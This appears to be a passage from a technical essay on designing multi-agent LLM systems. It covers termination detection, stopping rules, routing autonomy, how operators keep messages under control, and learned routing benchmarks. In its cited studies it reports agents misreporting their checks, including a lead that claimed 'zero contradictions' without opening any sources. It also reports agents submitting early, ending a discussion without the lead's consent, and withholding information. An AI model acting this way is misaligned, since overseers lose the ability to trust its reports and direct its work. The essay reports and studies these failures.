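The computer scientists Dijkstra and Scholten solved this problem in *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (1980). Their method suits work that starts with one message and spreads from there, as the shipping question does. Every message eventually gets an acknowledgement, which is a signal separate from any reply. Each agent's program keeps two counts:

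- C is the number of messages the agent has received but not yet acknowledged.
- D is the number of messages it has sent for which no acknowledgement has come back.

The agent can acknowledge most messages at any time. It acknowledges the message that woke it from idleness only when it has finished its work, has acknowledged every other message, and has a D of zero.

In the shipping example, the counts change as follows. Each cell gives C, then D.

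| Event | Order agent | Stock agent | Transport agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's question arrives | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The order agent sends its question to stock | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The question reaches stock | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stock's reply reaches the order agent | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The order agent acknowledges the reply | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stock acknowledges the question | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
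| The order agent's question reaches transport | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Transport's reply reaches the order agent | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| The order agent acknowledges the reply | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Transport acknowledges the question | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The order agent answers the customer and acknowledges the customer's question | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second row shows the moment when the monitor went wrong. Both agents are idle, but the order agent's D is 1, so it can't report that the work is over.

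The method also covers work that the order agent has no record of. Suppose the stock agent asks customs about a missing form after sending its reply. The stock agent's D stays at 1 until customs has finished, so it can't acknowledge the order agent's question, and the order agent can't acknowledge the customer's question.

Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the method never reports the end too soon. If a line connects each active agent to the agent whose message woke it, the lines form a tree that starts at the customer. An agent can leave the tree only when no other agent hangs from it, so the order agent always leaves last. They also prove that the report always comes if each agent sends finitely many messages.

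The method doubles the number of signals, but the programs exchange the acknowledgements, so the models don't use any tokens on them. The method assumes that nothing gets lost. If the stock agent's program crashes before acknowledging the question, the order agent's D never returns to zero, so the system also needs a time limit.

Agents can also wait for each other forever. The order agent might wait for the stock agent, the stock agent for the customs agent, and the customs agent for the order agent. Misra and Chandy, in *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes*, adapted the method to detect such a deadlock as well as normal termination. Many agent systems could benefit from something similar, since Shekkizhar and colleagues report that current systems cannot distinguish a pending request from a deadlock.

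Their lead agents often submitted their work before hearing back from the colleagues they had contacted. This happened more often in larger teams, where a message to many agents could set off conversations among them or run into a time limit. A program could prevent some of these early submissions by rejecting any answer while the lead agent's D is above zero. It would also need to let the lead give up on a colleague that never finishes, and the final answer should then mention the missing reply.

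### When chatter dies out by itself

The acknowledgement method can detect that an exchange has ended, but it can't make it end. If the stock agent thanks the order agent for its thanks, both are still sending messages, and the counts correctly show that the exchange hasn't ended.

Whether such chatter stops by itself depends on how many further messages each message prompts. Call the average *b*. The first message prompts *b* messages, these prompt *b*² between them, and so on, so the expected total is:

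1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b), if b is below 1

| b | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of messages | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

At 1 or above, the sum grows without limit. Two agents that answer every message have a *b* of exactly 1 and never stop.

If a message reaches *n* agents and each replies with probability *p*, it draws *b* = *np* replies on average. When the order agent broadcasts to its five colleagues, *b* reaches 1 at a reply probability of 20%. Swarms applies this calculation to its group chat, where every message goes to all the other agents. Each agent outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how inclined it is to speak, and the program posts its message only if the score exceeds a threshold.

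Adding agents can therefore turn an exchange that would end into one that never does. Suppose each agent replies to 16% of the messages it receives. A team of six has a *b* of 0.8 and sends 5 messages on average. With a seventh agent, *b* rises to 0.96 and the average to 25. With an eighth, *b* is 1.12 and the average has no bound. Swarms recommends raising the threshold as the group grows.

Even when *b* is above 1, some exchanges end early because nobody replies. If each of the five recipients replies 30% of the time, *b* is 1.5, and about 32% of exchanges end without intervention. The rest continue until something stops them. When *b* is below 1, a few exchanges can still be very long. At a *b* of 0.95 in the team of six, 35% of opening messages get no reply, but the total number of messages in an exchange has a standard deviation of about 78. A few short test runs are therefore weak evidence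 that a team's exchanges will stay short.

The calculation assumes that every message is equally likely to get a reply. In practice, replies often become less likely as the agents run out of things to say, and may become more likely when they disagree. The average chance of a reply is still easy to estimate from logs by dividing the number of replies by the number of messages that could have prompted them.

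The simplest way to lower *b* is to tell agents when to stay silent. The instructions for the Swarms chat describe silence as the default and give a few reasons to speak, such as correcting an error. The program also treats a badly formatted reply as silence. This stops chatter but can drop an answer that someone needed.

### Messages that don't show when to stop

Shorter messages can make an exchange longer. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave two agents a question that required information from two paragraphs to answer. Each agent had one of these paragraphs and four irrelevant ones. The agents alternated for up to eight turns and could finish early. They ran on three sizes of Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

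The experiment compared five kinds of message: the agent's full output with its reasoning, the output of the model's non-thinking mode, the conclusion alone, a brief summary, and the bare "artifact", which is the work itself without any account of what the agent did or still needs. Artifact-only messages often led to the best answers, but the agents took more turns and used about three times as many tokens. Huang and colleagues think the removed text contained the cues agents use to recognise that a conversation is over.

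They didn't test this explanation by putting only those cues back, but it fits their other experiment. In that experiment, four agents worked in a fixed order and didn't have to decide when to stop, and artifact-only messages were efficient.

The paper's message format has three fields: the action taken or required next, the evidence for it, and the result. With the smallest model on one set of questions, sending only the result used 12.9% more tokens than sending all three fields and lowered the answer score from 69.9 to 64.3. These conversations had only four turns, so the agents had little opportunity to continue them unnecessarily.

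An agent can briefly state that an exchange is over. The transport agent could reply, "The lorry leaves the northern warehouse on Thursday at 07:00 and arrives on Friday at 10:00. I need nothing further." A "no reply required" mark, as in *Allen*, would also signal the end, and the program could detect it without running a model.

### Stopping rules and how they fail

A stopping rule can fail in both directions:

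| Rule | Stops too early if | Stops too late if |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a stop phrase or calls a stop tool | It overestimates its progress, or quotes the phrase | It never writes the phrase |
| The team reaches a limit on rounds or tokens | The task needs more | The work was done long before |
| All the agents agree | They share a mistake | One of them holds out |
| A judge model decides | A wrong answer persuades it | It keeps asking for improvements |
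| A program checks the result | The check misses the fault | No answer passes |

Early evidence suggests that stop phrases and similar signals are unreliable. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified the failures of seven agent frameworks in a scheme called MAST. Failing to recognise when to stop accounted for 12.4% of the failures, stopping too early for 6.2%, and repeating steps for 15.7%. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, one agent ended a discussion without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive. The percentages are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often runs fail in these ways. They also come from older models, and current ones may follow stopping instructions better.

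Some agents running the newer models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested still submitted too early, and others kept asking fellow agents for information after being told it was unavailable. In a simulated company that gained new agents over time, whole teams got stuck in rounds of questions and never submitted anything.

A limit is the only rule in the table that always ends a run. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found a limit in almost every system where agents debate an answer. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. These incidents show why a limit is needed even if the agents usually stop by themselves.

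Choosing the limit is harder. The shipping question takes five rounds, so a limit of four would end the exchange before the customer gets an answer. With a limit of 50, two agents could keep exchanging thanks for 45 rounds after the answer. In *SILO-BENCH*, successful runs took 8.3 rounds on average and failed runs took 12.7, but these averages don't show how many successful runs a limit of ten would have cut off.

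The designer also has to choose what the limit counts. The Swarms chat counts posted messages, but every posted message makes each other agent run its model to decide whether to reply. In a team of six, a limit of 12 messages can therefore allow more than 50 model calls. When a limit ends a run, the system should label the result as unfinished, because the latest draft may look like a final answer.

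Longer debates don't necessarily give better answers. In most of the studies Tillmann reviewed, accuracy levelled off or peaked within about five rounds, and in one it fell after the second. Agents usually agreed within two or three rounds. Agreement is therefore a convenient signal for stopping, but weak evidence that the answer is right, especially if all the agents run on the same model or have seen the same facts. In the evacuation tasks, for example, groups agreed on the wrong town before the decisive facts came out.

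*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also identifies premature consensus and agents ignoring each other's corrections as causes of wrong answers. It examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often early agreement is harmless.

Unanimity can also be too strict. In one *SILO-BENCH* run with 100 agents, 86 submitted the same number and the other 14 submitted eleven different ones. A majority vote would have ended that run, while a rule of unanimity would have kept it going until the limit. In one study in Tillmann's review, the debate ended if the agents agreed, and a judge model chose the answer if they still disagreed after a fixed number of rounds. The judge did better than a majority vote. But a judge model has its own biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position in a list.

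The best rule is a check by a program, when somebody can write such a program. For the shipping question, the program could confirm that the promised lorry is in the timetable, leaves after the goods are packed, and arrives by Friday. Checks that agents make in conversation are less reliable. Cemri and colleagues attributed 8.2% of failures to missing or incomplete verification and 9.1% to incorrect verification. In *SILO-BENCH*, agents did some kind of verification in over 95% of runs, whether or not they got the right answer.

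Shekkizhar and colleagues never saw an agent return to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after accepting text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the sources. Such checks happened only where the system enforced them. In one case, a program compared two results, found a difference of 13.76, and returned a failure. A designer should therefore use an enforced check to decide whether to accept an answer, and set a limit that ends the exchange if no answer passes.

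### Getting every agent to stop on the same answer

In the shipping example, only the order agent answers the customer. When several agents each submit part of a result, they also have to stop on the same version of it. Suppose three agents hold the numbers 2 and 9, 1 and 5, and 0 and 7, and must sort them so that the first agent ends up with the two smallest. The first agent exchanges numbers with the second, now holds 1 and 2, and submits them before learning that the third agent has a 0. The team's result is therefore wrong, even though the first agent's answer was right for everything it had heard.

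*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. Each agent sees one segment of a list, and the team must sort the whole list using broadcast, unicast, or a shared store. Sorting is trivial for a conventional program, but the agents' success fell sharply as their number grew. They lost track of the shared state, followed different conventions, and failed to terminate consistently. *SILO-BENCH* includes a similar sorting task, in which DeepSeek-V3.1's agents were right 33% of the time with broadcast and 20% with either of the other channels.

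Yang and colleagues propose a three-part remedy. Agents consider the team's needs when sharing information, exchange basic facts about the whole dataset early, and use "single-commit verification", which ties the check to a single final submission. In the example with three agents, the first could keep its 1 and 2 as a draft until the team had checked the complete list. The remedy substantially improved success and efficiency, most of all with the shared store. The improvement comes from all three parts together, so it doesn't show how much the single commit contributes.

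Agents can do something similar by confirming the exact text before anyone submits. In the contract negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents whose records matched had compared the terms line by line before filing them. But if one agent never confirms, the others can't submit, so the team still needs a time limit and a rule for handling an unconfirmed draft.

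## Deciding who chooses the route: program, coordinator or agent

A time limit or an enforced check leaves the agents with only part of the decision about when to stop. A designer can divide the other routing decisions in the same way. The table shows who makes each decision in four common designs.

| Decision | Fixed workflow | Coordinator | Agents choosing within limits | Agents choosing freely |
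|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to send a message | Program | Coordinator | Agent, apart from questions that the program requires | Agent |
| Who receives it | Program | Coordinator | Agent, from a permitted list | Agent, from all its colleagues |
| In what order | Program | Coordinator | Agent, within the program's rules on what comes first | Agent |
| When to stop | Program, after the last step | Coordinator | Agent, but the program checks the answer and enforces a limit | Agents |

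In a fixed workflow, the program would send every delivery question to the stock agent and then to the transport agent, and the order agent would only write the answer. A coordinator could skip the transport agent if the goods were out of stock. But the coordinator is often a language model too, so this design may only move the routing decisions from several models to one.

An order agent that chooses its route freely could promise a customer the order for Friday without asking any other agent. With limits, the agent could still decide what to ask, but the program might reject any promise to the customer until the stock agent had replied.

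### Who is in charge and who gets the messages

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, describe a workflow by four choices that a designer can make separately:

- The control graph sets which agents may delegate work or hand over control, and to whom.
- The message graph sets who receives each output.
- The routing rule picks the next action, using what has happened so far and the remaining budget.
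- The state contract sets who may change a shared document, how the program merges changes, and where an interrupted run can resume.

For example, the control graph could let only the order agent assign work. The message graph could deliver the stock agent's reply to the transport agent as well. The routing rule could be to ask about lorries once the warehouse is known. The state contract could let only the stock agent change the packing time in the order's record, so that an order agent that misread the time couldn't overwrite it.

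Putting an agent in charge therefore doesn't mean that it chooses the route. A supervisor can follow a fixed list of steps or choose each step as the work goes on, and so can a group of equals. Krishnamaneni and Kurni checked the documentation of LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK in November 2026. They found that all four had documented ways for one agent to supervise others and for the next step to be chosen during a run. Three also had documented handoffs between equals, which developers can build in CrewAI from other features. The choice of framework therefore rarely determines who does the routing.

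It does matter how the designer arranges the agents, because this affects how many messages each one receives. Suppose nine workers each vote yes or no on a question:

| Arrangement | Messages delivered | Most received by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 9 | 9 |
| Three leads under a supervisor | 9 + 3 = 12 | 3 |
| Ring in which every vote reaches every worker | 9 × 8 = 72 | 8 |

All three arrangements give the same verdict if the leads forward the number of yes votes. If they forward only their own group's majority, the verdict can change. For example, if two groups have two yes votes each and the third has none, two of the three leads report a yes, although only four of the nine workers voted yes. Such a reversal occurs in 54 of the 512 possible sets of votes. A coordinator that works through leads therefore needs rules for what the leads pass on as well as for whom they may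 instruct.

### Counting an agent's options

An agent with *n* colleagues can continue working alone (loopback), stop, or message any group of at least one colleague. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, because each colleague is either in the group or not and the empty group is excluded. Loopback and stopping bring the total to 2ⁿ + 1 options. If the agent may use only loopback, unicast and stopping, it has *n* + 2.

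| Colleagues | All five moves | Loopback, unicast and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,025 | 12 |
| 20 | 1,048,577 | 22 |

The order agent has 33 options: one loopback, five unicasts, 25 multicasts, one broadcast and one way to stop. Over three steps without stopping, it could take 32³ = 32,768 different routes using all the moves, but only 6³ = 216 using the shorter list.

These counts measure autonomy only in part. An order agent that always asks stock, then asks transport, then answers the customer uses three of its 33 options, and the designer could remove the other 30 without changing its behavior. The counts also leave out how many of the routing decisions the agent makes and what it may write. An agent limited to unicasts can still reach all five colleagues in five steps, so the shorter list of options slows the spread of a message but doesn't prevent it.

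### A coding team that could message anyone

Agents can leave many of their options unused, as an experiment with coding agents shows. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 tasks from the ProgramBench benchmark. The agents get a program and its documentation. They can run the program but can't read its code, and they have to write a new program that behaves the same way. A lead agent can start up to five workers. Normally, a worker gets an assignment from the lead and returns a result at the end. In one experiment, every agent could also message any other agent that was working at the time.

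The agents sent 16.9 messages per task when GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role and the instructions were to use workers for planning, writing and testing. Workers sent 14.2 of these (84%) to the lead and 0.7 to each other, while the lead sent 2.0 to workers. An extra instruction to treat the other agents as collaborators raised the number of messages between workers to 1.0 per task.

The table shows how messaging changed the score, in points out of 100, for teams with the same instructions. Terra and Luna are cheaper models from the same family.

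| Lead | Workers | Messages per task | Workers' messages rejected | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 16.9 | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol | Luna | 13.8 | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra | Terra | 13.3 | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra | Luna | 14.3 | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna | Luna | 10.9 | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

No team clearly gained, and the teams with Luna workers lost points. The program rejected about half of those workers' messages, typically because they put the recipient in the wrong field or named an agent that didn't exist. The Sol team's messages were mostly progress reports to a lead that would receive each worker's result anyway. The workers' most common question was where to find the original program after they had overwritten their copy. Their instructions could have included its location in one line.

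The result probably depends on the task. In ProgramBench, the lead can keep track of the whole job, so workers have little reason to write to each other. The stock and transport agents have information that no other agent can look up, so their team needs messages to do its work.

Some agents also leave useful options unused. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents had instructions to maximise their group's revenue and lost nothing by sharing information. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while groups on the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. In the study, several capable models withheld information. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, while explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate. Both models are now old, but the finding fits the evacuation tasks, where requiring agents to exchange facts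 worked much better than permitting them to talk.

### Four tests of control

An operator has control over the agents' messages if it can predict, restrict, observe and stop them. The five moves do differently on these tests:

| Move | Predict | Restrict | Observe | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | There is no recipient to predict, but the number of steps can vary widely | A limit on steps | Only if the program records each step | Between any two steps |
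| Unicast | One of *n* recipients | A list of permitted recipients | One record per message | Until the recipient reads it |
| Multicast | One of 2ⁿ − *n* − 2 groups | Named groups or a maximum size | The record must list who was in the group at the time | Until the first recipient reads it |
| Broadcast | The recipients are certain, but the replies aren't | Removing the tool | One message, but possibly many replies | Until the first recipient reads it |
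| Termination | Only the latest possible time, if there is a limit | A check that rejects unfinished work | Only if the agent signals it, since a crashed agent is also silent | The operator can restart the work if the program has saved the contexts |

A message can be harder to control when it goes to fewer recipients. An agent with five colleagues can broadcast to only one set of recipients but can multicast to 25. Loopback reaches no colleagues, yet it is the hardest to observe because it doesn't appear in the message log. If the order agent wrongly concludes on its own that Friday is possible, the operator will see nothing until the customer gets the answer.

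The program can stop a message only before it enters the recipient's context. After that, it can delete the text, but this doesn't undo what the recipient has already written or done because of it. If the message was broadcast to five agents, the operator may have to check the work of all five.

### Adding control without removing useful choices

An operator can add some kinds of control without taking away any choice the agent needs, so more autonomy doesn't always mean less control. These include logs, budgets, lists of permitted recipients and approval steps, though each has drawbacks.

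A log leaves all 33 options open and lets the operator see the messages, but reading it takes the most work. With only brief instructions, the Sol teams in Samway and colleagues' experiment wrote about 13,700 characters of messages per task. At that rate, a thousand tasks would produce 13.7 million characters, so a program or another model would have to select what people read. A log also collects customers' data in one place, and it doesn't prevent any message by itself.

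A budget limits the total message text but lets the agent choose the recipients. With 2,000 tokens, the order agent can ask four questions of its choice, but it can't broadcast one to all five colleagues and receive their replies, because that takes 2,500. The budget also ends some work too early. After two questions about the Friday delivery, the agent has enough left to ask finance and customs about the unexplained hold, but not legal, which places one hold in five.

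If the designer takes the legal agent off the order agent's list, the order agent's options fall from 33 to 17. The order agent loses nothing if it never needs legal, but if legal placed the hold, the question has to go through another agent, which adds messages and opportunities for error. The list restricts only direct links. If the stock agent may write to legal, the customer's details can still reach legal through stock, so the designer has to check every path in the communication graph.

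The operator could require a person's approval only for broadcasts and let the order agent use its other 32 options without approval. If 50 broadcasts a day each take two minutes to approve, somebody spends 100 minutes a day on them while the agents wait. A person who approves nearly every request may also stop reading them carefully.

Checks take time, so the operator has to choose which cases to check, often those in which the agents disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated when this works for nine workers who vote on a yes-or-no question. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, the workers share a fault, such as a misleading document, and are wrong much more often. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time replaces the majority's verdict in about a quarter of cases. The table gives the percentage of final verdicts that are wrong.

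| Each worker's error rate when they share a fault | No checks | Checking close votes | Checking at random | Checking where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57 | 7.93 | 9.06 | 7.93 |
| 90% | 11.75 | 9.98 | 9.41 | 6.73 |

Close votes are the best ones to check at 80%, but at 90% checking them is worse than checking at random, because a shared fault then often makes all nine workers agree on the wrong answer. At that level, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and the best policy is to check them first. These figures come from a calculation with invented error rates, not from tests of language models, but they are still a good reason to check some unanimous decisions, if only to find out how often they are wrong.

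Taking decisions away from the agents doesn't guarantee control either. A fixed workflow is easy to predict, but if it keeps no records, it is hard to observe. A coordinator that is a language model can be as unpredictable as the agents it directs.

### Systems that split the decision

Several published systems divide the routing between a program and a model. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) gives the program nearly all of it. For every multiple-choice question, a model writes three sub-questions, three agents running on different models analyse one each, and a merging model reads the analyses and picks the answer. The agents never choose a recipient, and the program uses fixed rules to route messages and handle ties.

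Zhou and Chan call this design deterministic, which refers only to its coordination rules. The operator can predict which agents will receive each question and how many calls it will take, but the agents' responses can still change, for example when a provider updates its model. On 300 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, ORCH answered 81.3% correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best single model and 74.0% for a majority vote. It used about three times as many tokens as the vote and took 11.8 seconds per question instead of 3.0. The voting models returned only a choice of answer, while ORCH's agents each wrote an analysis of about 500 words, so the extra reasoning may explain the gain better than the routing does. Using past performance to choose which model splits the question and which one merges the answers brought no significant improvement.

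In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) has the model assess the situation and a fixed rule pick the action. Sun tested this on requests for calendar entries in which up to four details were missing or unclear. The model judged whether it had every detail, and the rule then created the entry or asked the user a question. With a small model, this succeeded every time. When the same model both judged and chose in one step, the success rate fell to 60% with three missing details and 10% with four.

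The separation also makes faults easier to find. With another model, the system succeeded 75% of the time when one detail was missing. The records showed that the model had correctly identified the missing detail and the rule had correctly called for a question, but the question was about something the user had already said. Allowing questions only about missing details raised success to 100%. In the shipping example, the order agent's model could report whether the agent had the warehouse and the packing time, and the program would send a question to stock if either was missing.

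In *AgentGate*, the model chooses one of four actions: call one agent, write a plan for several, answer directly, or escalate a request that raises a safety or permission problem. It picks the action first, then fills in the recipient and the details. Fixed rules can override the model, for example by always escalating requests with sensitive content. If the model's reported confidence is low, a stronger remote model makes the decision again.

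On 400 test requests, AgentGate picked the right action 94.25% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a program that searched and ranked the agents' descriptions, 74% for hand-written rules and 24% for a model with ordinary tool calls. The search program picked the right agent more often than AgentGate, at 92.25% against 88%. The model with ordinary tool calls did badly partly because it escalated far too often, with about three in four of its escalations unnecessary. AgentGate's model was specially trained for the task, but in a smaller test an untrained version with the same two steps picked the right action just as often. The short list of actions and the separate steps therefore seem to matter more than the training.

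The agents have more freedom in the system that Chen, You and colleagues (2025), in *Internet of Agents*, built. An agent with a task searches a directory for partners and opens a group chat with them. If it later receives a subtask that needs other skills, it can open a smaller chat for that. The chat is always in one of five states:

- In discussion, the agents exchange ideas and clarify the task.
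- In synchronous assignment, an agent receives a task and the chat pauses until it is done.
- In asynchronous assignment, the chat continues while the agent works.
- In "pause and trigger", the chat waits for particular tasks to finish.
- In conclusion, the agents sum up and the chat ends.

After each message, an agent's model chooses the next state and the next speaker, and only one agent speaks at a time. With six agents, the model has at most 5 × 6 = 30 combinations to choose from, close to the order agent's 33 options. But the states make the choices easier to follow, because the operator can see from the record whether the agents are still talking, waiting for work or finishing.

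### What happens when someone else decides

Samway and colleagues also tested how much the lead should decide. With brief instructions, Sol teams scored 61.8 when the program made the lead wait for its workers and 55.9 when the lead decided whether to wait. A lead that could decide often used partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished, but its team took 2.6 minutes per task instead of 6.5. Once the instructions told the lead to collect every report, both versions scored about 63.

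Telling the lead to use workers only for planning saved money without lowering the score. These teams scored 63.6 at $1.24 per task, compared with 63.2 at $2.55 when the lead used workers at every stage. A single agent scored 57.7 at $0.38. Raising the maximum number of workers from five to twenty didn't clearly improve scores, but it raised costs by 5% to 17% in seven of ten settings. The best restriction depends on the task, because planning probably matters less when the agents start from a clear outline of the program.

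Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. The largest comparison of team designs, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial research, web browsing and software repair, with the same tools and total computing budget for every design. In the independent design, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinator assigns and combines the work. In the decentralised design, all the agents debate with each other. The hybrid design has a coordinator but also lets agents send some messages to each other.

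| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The 17.2-fold figure is for the independent design, in which agents send each other nothing, so it isn't evidence against letting agents talk to each other. Kim and colleagues estimated it from records of the agents' work as a measure of the extra work that errors cause, not of how often agents fail. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the tasks, only 1.18 times the 53.4% that a single agent failed. After the researchers accounted for other differences between the designs, error amplification didn't significantly predict success.

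The centralised and decentralised designs have similar average scores, but the results vary greatly between tasks. On financial research, where agents can study separate sources at the same time, a coordinator raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, and debate raised it to 60.9%. Debate did slightly better than a coordinator on web browsing and office tasks. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

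Teams also tended not to help when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On two of the task sets, this threshold correctly predicted in 94% of cases whether a team would help. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. Their newest models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a designer should test a current model alone before building a team around it.

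The comparison gives little evidence about how much choice to give each agent, because in the decentralised design every agent debates with all the others and none selects its recipients. A fair test of autonomy would keep the same agents, tools and links and change only who picks the next recipient.

Until somebody runs that test, a designer can decide case by case. The program can send the stock question, because the order agent always needs the answer. The order agent can choose whom to ask about a hold, because the likely source depends on the order. The program should make the order agent wait for the replies, because the coding teams' leads handled that decision badly.

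## Improving routing through experience and training

If the order agent chooses whom to ask about a hold, it should choose better after a hundred holds than after one. A program can record how earlier requests turned out and show the agent the record. A developer can also train the agent on practice tasks before it starts work, or train a small neural network that chooses for it. Unlike hand-written limits on routing, these methods change which options the agent picks without removing any.

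### Q-routing

An early way to learn routes from experience is Q-routing, from Boyan and Littman's *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks* (1993). Each machine on a computer network keeps a table of how long a packet for each destination would take through each neighbour. It sends the packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate, and that neighbour immediately returns its own best estimate of the remaining time. The sender then corrects its table:

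new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observed delay + neighbour's estimate − old estimate)

The observed delay is the time the packet waited at the sender plus the time it took to reach the neighbour. Adding the neighbour's estimate to this delay gives a new value, and the learning rate sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the observed delay is 2, and the neighbour's estimate is 5, so the new value is 7. With a learning rate of 0.5, which Boyan and Littman usually used, the estimate moves halfway there, to 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 5 − 10) = 8.5. If the delay and the neighbour's estimate are the same for the next packet, the estimate falls to 7.75. Each machine can update its estimates without a map of the network and before the packet reaches its destination.

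In a simulated network of 36 machines, Q-routing did about as well as shortest-path routing when traffic was light and much better when it was heavy. In heavy traffic, the shortest paths overloaded two machines in the middle of the network, while Q-routing learned to send some packets by longer routes. It also adapted quickly when links failed.

But when traffic became light again, Q-routing adapted slowly and never returned to the shortest paths. A machine corrects its estimate only for the neighbour it uses. If it estimates that one route takes 12 units of time when it really takes 6, and another route takes 8, it will keep using the slower route and never correct the estimate. The language models that settled on the worse of two peers after a few questions had a similar problem.

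Boyan and Littman tried to fix this by having each machine request current estimates from all its neighbours before every decision. This worked in light traffic. In heavy traffic, the machines kept switching between two crowded routes, and plain Q-routing was faster.

Language-model agents could use the same table with tokens or rounds in place of delivery time. Identifying the destination is harder, because a packet carries its destination address but the order agent doesn't know who placed the hold. The table would need categories such as "hold on an export order" and would help only with questions that fit one of them.

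### Finding tools without a map

Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Q-routing in DecArena, their benchmark for agents that see only their neighbours. Its networks have 10 to 1,000 agents with about six neighbours each. Each network contains 372 tools from a bank of more than 100,000, and each tool belongs to one agent. A tool uses its owner's secret key to turn a piece of text into a code, so nobody can guess the code.

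The easiest tasks require running one to three tools on the same text. Harder tasks also require combining the results with another tool, and the hardest require passing the combined result through one more. Only the agent that receives the task sees all of it, and that agent submits the answer. The others reject, answer or forward requests, and can return one result while forwarding the rest.

DecArena has three measures, each out of 100:

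- Success is the percentage of tasks with exactly the right final output.
- Collaboration looks at the necessary tools that belong to other agents. It averages the percentage that the agents asked for, the percentage whose results came back, and the percentage whose results they used correctly.
- Efficiency is higher when requests visit fewer agents, go to fewer neighbours at a time, and take fewer rounds.

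These are the main results for Qwen3.8 27B:

| Method | Success | Collaboration | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 5.2 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Untrained agent with a history of its requests | 5.0 | 30.3 | 36.1 |
| Untrained agent with instructions to collaborate | 7.8 | 37.6 | 60.3 |
| Broadcast to all neighbours | 40.6 | 68.7 | 45.7 |
| Q-routing | 5.0 | 22.0 | 80.1 |
| GraphHarness | 53.7 | 58.1 | 71.5 |

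High efficiency can mean that the agents gave up early. With another model, Muse Glimmer 30B, Q-routing scored 99.3 for efficiency but solved 1.7% of the tasks.

Q-routing probably did badly because this version learns much less from each request than the original 1993 method. An agent updates its table only when a result comes back, and agents that solve one task in twenty get few results. A neighbour that has failed ten times has the same score, zero, as one the agent has never tried. The language model also makes the final choice and can ignore the table. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

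### Warm-up and memory in GraphHarness

In GraphHarness, Cheng and colleagues' own method, the agents warm up on separate practice tasks before the test. Each agent starts with a summary of its own tools and exchanges it with its neighbours. It then merges their summaries into its own and exchanges again. After two exchanges, an agent can know about the tools of agents two steps away, which it has never contacted. The program then keeps these summaries fixed during the test.

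The agents also keep a memory. After each request, the model updates its notes on which neighbour it chose and what came back. For a new request, it scores every neighbour using the warm-up summary, the notes and the history of the current task. If the order agent had no direct link to the legal agent, it could learn from the warm-up that the stock agent has one, and from its notes whether the stock agent forwards such questions.

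The warm-up contributes a lot. With Muse Glimmer, agents with only the memory solved 20.6% of the tasks, and agents with both solved 38.9%. With Gemma 12B, the figures were 17.5% and 28.1%. So part of GraphHarness's success comes from a directory that the agents build together before they start and that the untrained agents don't have.

### How far to trust the DecArena results

The headline gain of 48.5 points is GraphHarness's lead over the untrained agent. Its lead over broadcast is 13.1 points, and broadcast scores 10.6 points higher on collaboration. An appendix with results for more models makes the comparison less favourable still:

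| Model | Broadcast: success | GraphHarness: success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 15.7 | 35.1 |
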